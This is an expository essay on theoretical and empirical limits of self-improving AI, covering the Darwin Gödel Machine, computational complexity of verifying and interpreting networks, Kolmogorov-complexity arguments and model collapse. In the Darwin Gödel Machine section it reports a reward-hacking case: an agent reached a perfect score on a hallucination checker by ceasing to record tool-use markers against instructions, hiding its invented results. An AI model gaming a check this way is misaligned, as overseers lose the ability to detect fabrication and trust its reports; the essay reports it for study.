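For this score, the loss is less serious than it sounds. Running a candidate that outputs 1 is enough to prove that it does so. A gate with reasonably strong axioms will therefore miss an improvement only if the present program runs forever and the gate cannot prove that it does. If the system starts from a program that it can prove scores 0, the gate misses no improvements. The loss is greater when the score depends on infinitely many inputs, because the candidate's success may then be unprovable as well. In either case, knowing that the gate can miss infinitely many useful changes is not enough to work out what share of them it would miss.

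### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but drops the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so they test changes on programming tasks instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and scaffolding, the ordinary code that lets the model run commands and edit files.

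In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. The agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The new version goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but a later version could replace a chosen passage. Other versions made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best.

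Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row is the best evidence on recursion. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11, so recursion contributed to the gain in this experiment, but accounted for less than half of it. The improved agents also broke their successors less often. About 51% of new versions in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the changes.

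The researchers had deliberately made the first agent very simple, which left plenty of room for improvement. The gains carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, but the corresponding gain on Polyglot was only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The system could change its prompts, tools and working methods, all written in Python. It could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept these rules fixed to save computation, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a system rewrites the process that selects its improvements, as a Gödel machine can.

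In their review of self-improving systems, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe two later variants that change how the system judges its agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates an agent's value from the long-term success of its descendants, not just its own score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but in separate periods so that the standard doesn't constantly shift.

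### Improvement without a guarantee

The theorems of Gödel and Löb limit what an agent can prove about its successors, but they don't determine whether those successors will be better. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without proving anything, and requiring a strict guarantee of improvement could even have limited its progress. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both, and a Gödel machine could have accepted them only by proving in advance that they would lead to later improvements that made up for the lower scores.

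Tests can still let through bad changes that a valid proof would rule out. A bad change does little harm in a coding agent that runs in an isolated environment, because the archive keeps the earlier versions. It would matter much more in a system that could do irreversible harm, where a designer might reasonably give up many improvements for a guarantee.

But proof doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to stop the model from inventing the results of tools it had never used. Their checker looked for markers that the agent recorded whenever it used a tool, and treated a marker in the model's own text as a sign of invention. One agent got a perfect score by no longer recording the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented results, but the checker could no longer detect them. A proof that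 this change would raise the score would have been valid, so a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could have made the same change.

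## How much it costs to analyse a program that can be analysed

A question about a program can be decidable and still take too long to answer. For example, the halting problem is decidable for a computer with limited memory, but even a small memory has far too many possible states to check. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. A self-improving system may get larger with each rewrite, so its chances of understanding itself depend on whether the work of analysis grows faster than its ability to do that work.

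### P, NP, coNP and exponential time

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most some polynomial number of steps in the input's length n, such as n² or 5n³. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof. EXP, or exponential time, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in at most 2^(p(n)) steps for some polynomial p. For an input of length 100, a computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes n² steps in ten microseconds, but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2^n steps.

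The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes it true. Anyone who has the right values can check them quickly, but 100 variables have 2^100 possible combinations. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. The opposite question, whether a formula is false for every choice of values, is coNP-complete.

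Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. By contrast, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems in EXP are not in P, so EXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Halting by a deadline, equivalence and shorter formulas

Running a program for T steps shows whether it halts within T steps. But T can be very large even when the question is short. The number 10^30 has only 31 digits, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 32,000 years to run that many. When T is written in ordinary digits, the problem is EXP-complete, and its difficulty doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If a predictor reliably answers in fewer than T steps, a program can run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. T grows exponentially with the number of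 digits used to write it.

Deciding whether a program halts on a given input within T steps is in P if T is written as a row of T marks, because the question is then at least T symbols long and simulating T steps takes time polynomial in that length. With T written the same way, deciding whether some input makes the program halt within T steps is NP-complete. This second problem is closer to the one a tester faces when looking for an input that crashes a program.

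Before a system replaces one of its routines with a faster one, it may need to check whether the two compute the same function. For logic circuits without loops, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, this problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a single input on which the circuits differ proves that they are not equivalent. It is as hard as any problem in coNP because comparing a circuit with one that always outputs "false" checks whether the first circuit is false on every input, which is itself a coNP-complete problem.

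If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide equivalence for all circuits. The problem might still take less than exponential time, since some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Showing that it takes exponential time requires a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, under which even a simple form of SAT takes exponential time.

Finding a shorter version of a formula seems to be harder still. The formula "(x and y) or (x and not y)" is equivalent to "x", as checking four cases confirms. In general, though, even checking that a shorter candidate agrees with the original is coNP-complete. The full question is "is there a shorter formula that agrees with the original on every input?", and problems of this form make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. In 2008 Buchfuhrer and Umans proved that deciding whether a formula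 has an equivalent of at most a given length is complete for this class, if a translation between problems may use several questions instead of one. This problem would also be in P if P equalled NP, so calling it hard assumes that they differ.

The same pattern appears when an engineer wants to remove a sensor from a controller without changing any of its decisions. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considers controllers in which a circuit calculates a score for each action. When every combination of readings can occur, checking whether a sensor is unnecessary is coNP-complete, even with two actions. If some combinations never occur, the engineer may have to choose between sensors. For example, if two sensors always agree, either can be removed, but removing both could change the decisions. Finding a small enough set of sensors to keep is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

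### Verifying a neural network

The halting problem doesn't arise for a neural network of fixed size. Many networks consist largely of nodes called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If we knew which of the two cases applied at every node, we could use standard methods for linear equations and inequalities to search for an input that breaks a given rule. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases.

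*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether some input violates the property, since a violating input is easy to check. Deciding whether every input satisfies the property is coNP-complete.

The paper "Reluplex" tests a verification method of the same name on 45 neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which are nodes with two possible cases, so there were up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex puts off choosing between the two cases at a node for as long as it can. Choosing for about 10% of the nodes was often enough to determine the cases at all the others.

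One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, averaging about 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million choices between cases in total. In a test of a different property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice differed from that of the lookup table the network was meant to replace.

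The same networks are now a routine test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks. The largest network there had 138 million weights, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some questions about that network allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. Many openly released language models have hundreds of billions of weights. The competition's vision transformers, which are related in design to language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000, after their designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible.

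These tools also need an exactly stated property, such as "no small change to this image alters the label", and nobody has a comparable formula for "is better at research".

### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, a "circuit" is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every standard transformer.

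| Question about a network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Does the output on one given input survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete |
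| Which neurons respond strongly to all of one set of inputs and to none of another? | Polynomial time |
| Which circuit reproduces the output on one given input and contains at least one known neuron that it cannot do without? | Polynomial time |

Finding small circuits is still hard in a network with few layers. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximation of the smallest circuit in all five senses they consider. The fourth question becomes manageable when the chosen group is small, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets to test.

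The last question is much easier than the first because it drops the limit on the circuit's size. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and its output changes when all of them are removed. We can put the neurons in any order, remove the first 500 and test the output. If it is unchanged, we try removing the first 750, and if it has changed, we try removing only the first 250. About ten such tests find a point where the remaining circuit still works but removing the next neuron breaks it. We then know one neuron that this circuit needs, although hundreds of others in it may contribute nothing.

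Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove components one at a time, are well suited to finding this easier kind of circuit. This would explain why the methods give interesting results in some cases but often return circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence of a related weakness in one common method, whose circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour.

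### The Munchausen obstacle

The Munchausen obstacle is Yampolskiy's suggestion that a system may outgrow its ability to analyse itself. As a system becomes more complex, he writes, "it may take exponentially more intelligence to understand itself", but he gives no calculation to support "exponentially". In the longer version of his catalogue, he also guesses that creating recursively self-improving software is "likely to be NP-Complete", because some problems about how a system should divide its thinking time are. But creating such software isn't a precisely defined set of yes-or-no questions, and only such a set can be NP-complete.

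A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples of parts whose interactions may need to be checked. The table compares a system of 1,000 parts with one of 2,000, under four assumptions about what has to be checked.

| What the system must check | 1,000 parts | 2,000 parts | Growth in analytic capacity needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
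| Every pair | 499,500 | 1,999,000 | About 4 times |
| Every triple | 166,167,000 | 1,331,334,000 | About 8 times |
| Every possible subset | About 10^301 | About 10^602 | About 10^301 times |

Suppose a system's analytic capacity doubles whenever its number of parts doubles. The time it needs to check each part separately stays the same, but the time it needs to check every pair of parts doubles. After ten doublings, checking every pair takes about 1,000 times as long as it did at first, and checking every triple takes about a million times as long. If capacity quadrupled each time the number of parts doubled, the time needed to check every pair would stay the same, but the time needed to check every triple would still double.

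Yampolskiy's exponential growth corresponds to the last row. If every subset of parts needs its own check, each extra part doubles the work, so a system that doubled its analytic capacity could handle only one more part. The obstacle would then be almost impossible to avoid. But a system of 1,000 parts could not have checked all its subsets to begin with, so it would not have had a complete self-analysis even before it grew.

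A system that keeps its earlier results doesn't have to start again after every change. Adding one part to 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs to check, whereas starting again would mean checking all 500,500. Yampolskiy suspects that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than proving something about completely new code. He also cites results showing that solving a problem again after a small change can be as hard as solving it the first time, even with the old solution available. These results are compatible with his suspicion because they concern worst cases, and many changes have only local effects.

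A program can also improve without growing. For example, a faster sorting method may have no more parts than a slow one. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved its code without analysing it completely. The Munchausen obstacle therefore limits self-improvement only if further gains require an understanding that the system no longer has the resources to reach.

Some evidence suggests that analysis can fall behind the growth of the systems being analysed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observed that most detailed work on the internal mechanisms of networks had covered small models, while the leading models were growing far faster. But this compared human research with the size of AI models, so it doesn't show how quickly a system's ability to analyse itself would grow.

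AI systems can also speed up the development of analysis tools. The tool vibecheck, for example, came second of thirteen in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues say its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. This shows that a system's programming skill can contribute to the capacity for analysis, but it is not self-understanding, because vibecheck checks networks that are tiny compared with leading language models.

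### Hard problems that are often easy in practice

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and those that arise in practice may be much easier. A modern SAT solver chooses a value for a variable and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it, which can rule out an enormous number of other combinations at once. Chip designers routinely use these solvers to check that an optimised circuit computes the same function as the original, although circuit equivalence is coNP-complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuralSAT, a tool that applies the same technique to neural networks and came second in that year's competition.

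Solvers still fail on some short formulas. One family of these falsely states that n + 1 pigeons can each have a separate hole when there are only n holes. A person can refute these formulas by counting, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the basic form of reasoning behind the solvers needs exponentially many steps to do so. A solver's success therefore depends on whether its method suits the structure of the problem. The evidence that typical cases are easier than the worst case is good for small neural networks and narrow properties, as with ACAS Xu, but it doesn't extend to complete explanations of large models.

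Accepting approximate answers can also reduce the computation an analysis needs. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verification tool NNV has a statistical method that can handle larger networks and inputs than its exact methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees. How much an approximation misses depends on the inputs it ignores. Simas tested a classifier that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

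Someone who relied on the tests would have removed four blocks too many. That mistake would matter if an attacker could choose the inputs. If the classifier only ever received ordinary images of digits, the mistake would do no harm, and the smaller version might be an improvement.

### Building systems that are easier to analyse

Simas got the exact answer by comparing groups of inputs instead of running the classifier on all 4.3 billion. This worked because the classifier was a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups that share a prediction. More generally, Simas shows that some analyses take only polynomial time when the designer supplies a suitable way of dividing up the system. Finding the division and checking that it is correct take extra work.

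Modular design uses this idea to limit the number of interactions. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts in 50 modules of 20, and parts in different modules can affect each other only through the modules' interfaces. There are 190 pairs of parts inside each module and 1,225 pairs of modules, which makes 10,725 pairs to check instead of 499,500. Doubling the system to 100 modules raises the total to 23,950, a little over twice as many. If each module connects to no more than five others, the number of pairs to check grows in proportion to the number of modules.

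This saving requires that modules affect each other only through their interfaces. Programmers can enforce that in ordinary code, and verified software such as the seL4 kernel shows that designing for analysis can work. The evidence for trained networks is weaker. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that automatic circuit discovery was more efficient and gave better results when training placed related neurons close together. Adolfi and colleagues accept that ordinary trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it.

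Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program used to create tests for the 2026 competition, turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A verifier can treat a ReLU as a simple linear node if it is always in the same case for the inputs in question, so Relusplitter replaces these ReLUs with nodes that can be in either case. Two-level lattice networks, by contrast, have a special design with its own fast verification algorithms, though the competition's examples had only two inputs and one output.

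A self-improving system could choose the easiest to analyse among equivalent designs, which would avoid some of the rising difficulty assumed in the Munchausen obstacle. But a design that is easier to analyse may be less capable. The competition's simplified vision transformers labelled only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, while ordinary image networks get more than 95% right on the same collection. Part of that gap probably comes from training the small networks to resist deliberate tampering, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses just from being made easier to verify.

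## Whether a program can build one more capable than itself

Yampolskiy sketches a proof by contradiction that no program can produce one more capable than itself. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X, but rewrites itself into a version that can. Because R produced the new version, the rewriting was one step in a process that began with R and ended with a solution to X. R could therefore solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption.

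### Solving a problem eventually and solving it in time

The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. In the assumption it means what R can do in its present form, with the time and memory it has, while in the conclusion it covers everything that running R would eventually produce, including the work of any program R writes. There is no contradiction, because R can fail at X today and still start a process that eventually solves X.

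Suppose R has to sort lists of 1,000,000 numbers in under a minute each, on a computer that makes a billion comparisons per second. R begins with the seven-line sorting program, which misses the deadline because it needs about 10^12 comparisons on a bad list, or 17 minutes. R then searches for an hour and finds merge sort, which needs fewer than 20 million comparisons and finishes in a fiftieth of a second. R "could already" sort the list this way only by spending an hour inventing merge sort first, which is no use to anyone who needs the list within a minute. R has to do the search just once, so over 1,000 bad lists, R and its successor together take about an hour, while the old version would take more than eleven days.

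If "can solve" means "would eventually lead to a solution", Yampolskiy's conclusion is correct for a program that receives nothing from outside. No chain of successors will solve a problem unless running R would eventually have led to a solution. This rules out deciding the halting problem for all programs, for example, but it doesn't prevent speed gains like those in the sorting example.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that a builder must be as smart as what it builds, comparing it to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* says that this kind of argument would also rule out evolution and children's learning.

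Yampolskiy also mentions an analogy between a machine that produces more intelligence and a perpetual motion machine, but physicists know of no law that conserves intelligence. A computer can copy merge sort any number of times, and each copy saves far more work than it takes to make.

### The shortest program for an object

A more serious version of the argument measures information instead of ability. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of digits or the text of a program, is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. As *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) explains, a string of n ones has very low complexity, because a program for it has to contain little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits. A program that prints a million ones therefore needs about 20 bits, plus a fixed amount for the print instruction.

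Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language matters little, since changing it alters the complexity of every object by at most a fixed amount (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

A program that receives no input cannot output anything much more complex than itself, no matter how long it runs or how much it prints. If a 5,000-bit program prints an object, that object's complexity is at most 5,000 bits, because complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the object.

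### Mahoney's log n result

Matt Mahoney (2008), in a mailing-list post titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside advice or an external test of fitness. He later wrote a draft paper with a definition of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. It describes an endless sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that all have the same goal, a fixed way of scoring outputs. Each program writes the next, and each does better than the one before when both have the same time to run.

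The complexity of the nth program is easy to bound, because a short program can produce it:

```
program = P₁
repeat n − 1 times
    program = whatever program writes
print program
```

These lines contain the text of P₁, the number n and a fixed set of instructions. Only n changes as the sequence gets longer, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. The complexity of Pₙ is therefore at most that of P₁ plus a fixed amount and roughly log₂ n bits. After a million rewrites, the log₂ n term is about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy infers from this that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

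Those 20 bits may not describe anything useful. Mahoney's critics on the list discussed the simpler claim that a machine can never output a machine more complex than itself, and Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample. In it, each machine builds an exact copy of itself except for a model number, which goes up by one each time. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. So at some point a machine must output one more complex than itself, even though the only addition is a longer model number.

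McCabe (2008) quoted the counterexample in his reply and agreed with it, but thought complexity was the wrong thing to measure. A billion identical PCs can do far more work than one, but their Kolmogorov complexity is not much greater, since a program can describe one PC and add "make a billion of these".

Mahoney was not satisfied with the definition. Denis (2008), another participant on the list, quotes a message in which Mahoney concedes that it fails to distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that would produce better output if it ran longer. He wanted to add the requirement that a self-improving system use only information available at the start, so he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. His log n result therefore applies to a much narrower process than what most people mean by self-improvement.

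### Why complexity is not capability

Mahoney's bound would limit self-improvement only if a more capable program had to be more complex, and often it isn't. A commenter on *contra anton* compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is simpler and makes better predictions. Complexity can also rise without any benefit. Yudkowsky points out that a system could increase its own complexity by adding "a bucket of random bits".

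AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in 2018, is a well-known example of capability that came from computation. As Finzi and colleagues describe it, the program started with only the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, both short, and played against itself, without records of human games, until it was better than any human. The trained network was large, but its Kolmogorov complexity was small, because anyone could reproduce it from the rules, the learning algorithm, the number of games and the seed for the program's random choices.

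Another commenter on *contra anton* imagines AlphaZero after one game of self-play and after 10^20 games. The two versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their descriptions differ only in the few characters that give the number of games. But only the second can play Go well without further training. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is nearly the same for a finished result and a recipe for obtaining it. Equating the two is also the mistake in the proof by contradiction.

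Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a few simple rules for turning cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but one with less has to learn which shapes recur and how they move, so its model contains more structure than the rules themselves. In this sense computation can create information, although they warn that the structure may not help with a particular task.

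*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) illustrates the point with a search problem. If one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize and each is equally likely, finding it takes 10 bits of information. Someone who opens 512 boxes gains 5.5 bits on average. Opening the rest provides the remaining 4.5 bits on average, although nobody has added anything to the boxes. A law that fixes the total at 10 bits doesn't determine how much a searcher has found so far.

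A program's complexity does limit how capable it can become. Suppose a solver correctly decides whether each program of up to N bits halts. A program containing this solver could run all the ones that halt and then print the first string that none of them printed. That string has a complexity of more than N bits, so the program that printed it must be about N bits long, and nearly all of that length is the solver. A closed system of 5,000 bits can therefore never decide the halting problem for all programs of 10,000 bits, however it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks practical systems would stay far below it. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for all machines with 50.

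### Data from the world

If a program receives input, the bound on its output's complexity rises to the complexity of the program and the input together, plus a fixed amount. A million rewrites without input add at most about 20 bits, but one megabyte of measurements can add up to 8 million bits. Mahoney's limit therefore has no practical effect on a system that reads files, runs experiments or talks to people.

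A program can learn some facts only from outside itself. If someone flips a coin and hides it, the program cannot rewrite itself into a successor that knows how the coin landed. A commenter on *contra anton* thinks this is the true core of the complexity argument, but denies that believers in recursive self-improvement have overlooked it. An AI has not yet drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, or studied all the data it could download, so it could still improve by doing more of either. Sebastian Benthall has based an argument about the speed of self-improvement on a separate question, how fast new data can arrive.

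Outside data help more with some subjects than others. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars tells an observer where in the universe it is, but little about mathematics that it couldn't have worked out without looking. A closed system could thus get much better at mathematics without learning anything new about real-world chemistry.

### Programs that nobody can prove to be the best

If self-improvement has a natural end point, it is the best possible version of the program. Yampolskiy speculates that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will reach it and then shrink their code to the smallest program with that level of ability. A system that reached this point usually could not prove that it had.

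The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. *The Halting Probability Omega* (Chaitin, 2006) shows that elegance is almost never provable. The argument uses a program P that searches through all the proofs in some formal theory until it finds a proof that a program larger than P is elegant. P then runs that program and prints its output. But P would then be a smaller program with the same output, so the larger one would not be elegant. If the theory proves only true statements, P never finds such a proof, so the theory cannot prove that any program larger than P is elegant.

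If a program needs N bits to generate a theory's proofs, the theory can't prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant (the shortest that produces its output), where c is a constant. There are finitely many programs up to that length, so, as *Algorithmic information theory* puts it, a formal system can show "only finitely many" to be elegant. The same reasoning applies to the shortest program that computes a given function. A system may still be able to prove that a 9,000-bit program does the same job as its current 10,000-bit one, and switch to it, but it can't determine whether an 8,000-bit program would also work.

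In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, even if we ignore small differences. However large a speed-up we choose, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. For one such problem, whenever a program takes t steps on one of those inputs, another program takes at most log₂ t, so a billion steps become about 30. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and this never ends. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and they aren't ones that people need to solve. For these problems, his theorem guarantees that there is always room for improvement, though it is sometimes listed among the limits on self-improvement. However, no algorithm can generate the sequence of ever faster programs, as Marcus Hutter notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined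 Problems*.

Hutter found a way round Blum's theorem. Hutter (2000), in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, considers only programs that come with a proof of correctness. His algorithm starts from any program that solves a problem and searches through all proofs, much as the Gödel machine does, for other programs that provably do the same job within a provable time limit. Meanwhile it runs the most promising one found so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the running time on an input x as roughly

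5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proved time limit of any such rival program, and d and c depend on the rival but not on x. For large enough inputs the last term hardly matters, and when t is also quick to calculate, the algorithm takes about five times as long as the rival's limit.

Hutter's algorithm is nearly optimal in theory, but it would take far too long to finish because c includes the search for the proof. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and a blind search for a 1,000-bit proof may have to go through a large part of them. Proofs about useful programs are usually much longer. The algorithm still matters for the complexity argument because it is only slightly longer than the program it starts from, so even an enormous gain in speed on large inputs need not make a program much more complex.

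A system can keep improving without identifying the best possible version, because it only has to compare its present version with a candidate. Programmers routinely adopt faster methods this way. Improvement stops when the system reaches the best version, whether or not it can identify it as the best. Any method that sorts 1,000,000 numbers by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort needs at most about 19 million. A self-improving sorter that counted only comparisons could therefore improve very little on merge sort. Yampolskiy makes the same point about checkers, for which researchers have computed perfect play.

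A self-improving program can also get stuck long before it reaches the best version. Yampolskiy imagines a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up code, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would find nothing to change. A faster version might still exist, but this compiler's methods could not find it.

### Models that learn from their own outputs

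The information argument has a modern counterpart in language models trained on text written by earlier models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained this way get worse from one generation to the next, losing the rarest kinds of data first. They called this model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite a 2024 study by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, which found that even a very small share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving performance.

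Zenil analyses a simplified version that isolates one cause. Suppose a model stores only the probabilities that a marble drawn from a bag is red or blue. To train its successor, the model generates 100 imaginary draws, and the successor adopts their proportions. If 53 of the draws are red, the successor gives red a probability of 53%. Diversity, measured as the chance that two draws have different colours, falls on average by 1% with every generation, and after 500 generations less than 1% of it is left. Eventually one colour disappears, and no later successor can bring it back.

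In the first version of his paper, Zenil claimed to prove that a system must collapse as the share of fresh outside data in its training falls towards zero, whatever its architecture. He concluded that an intelligence explosion was not near for systems of this kind. He withdrew the general claim in a later version. In his model, collapse depends on the total influence of the fresh data over time, not on its share in any one round.

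Suppose fresh data make up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. The share falls towards zero, but after 99 rounds only 1% of the model's original error remains, and the error continues to shrink. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error remains forever. This calculation assumes that each model learns its training mixture perfectly. With finite samples, Zenil's condition for success also requires the number of samples to grow fast enough to keep the noise small compared with the correction.

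Keeping old data also helps. If each successor in the marble example learns from the original 100 real draws and all the imaginary ones generated since, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the expected loss of diversity stays below 1% however long the process runs. Zenil uses this difference in how old data is treated to explain the apparently conflicting findings on model collapse. Studies that found collapse mostly replaced the old data in each round, while others that kept or corrected it found models could remain stable.

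A model that learns only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy. To get better, it needs something that favours good outputs over bad ones. Suppose a model solves a type of problem correctly in 10% of its attempts. It makes 1,000 attempts, a reliable checker keeps the 100 or so correct ones, and the successor learns to imitate only those. If the successor learns perfectly, it will always solve that type of problem correctly, although it has seen no human-written solutions. The method fails only if the first model never succeeds, because the checker then has nothing to keep.

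An imperfect checker can still work, but the kind of mistake it makes matters. Suppose it also accepts 5% of the wrong answers. The successor then learns from 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and is wrong about 31% of the time. If the checker's mistakes are random, a second round reduces this to about 2%. But if it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the successor's remaining errors will all be of that kind, so they will all pass the next round and the error rate will stay at 31%.

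In his revised version, Zenil accepts that self-play in chess or Go, proof checkers in mathematics and speed tests for programs can support improvement with almost no human data. The rules of the game or of logic provide a standard that the model cannot change by producing more text. He thinks the difficult case is a system that has to improve its own standard. In open-ended science, for example, a researcher may have to decide what to measure and which instruments to build before any result can count as a success. A system that makes those decisions itself could mistake agreement with its own assumptions for evidence, unless the experiments it chooses can prove it wrong.

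## What current AI systems know of their own workings

A reader could follow every line of the sorting program in the earlier examples. Yudkowsky's imagined seed AI would have been far longer, but still made of code whose parts had purposes. For today's language models, by contrast, programmers write a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, and training sets the weights, which determine nearly everything the system can do.

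### Readable code and unreadable weights

The code that runs a language model can fit into a few hundred lines. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, and uses the result to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

A single artificial neuron shows why reading the code doesn't help much. Suppose the code calculates 2x + 2y + b, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0. If b is −3, the neuron outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If b is −1, it outputs "yes" when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The same code computes either function, depending on b. Trying all four possible inputs reveals what this neuron does, but that approach is hopeless for a model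 with 405 billion weights. Training also leaves no comments or design documents explaining what each weight is for.

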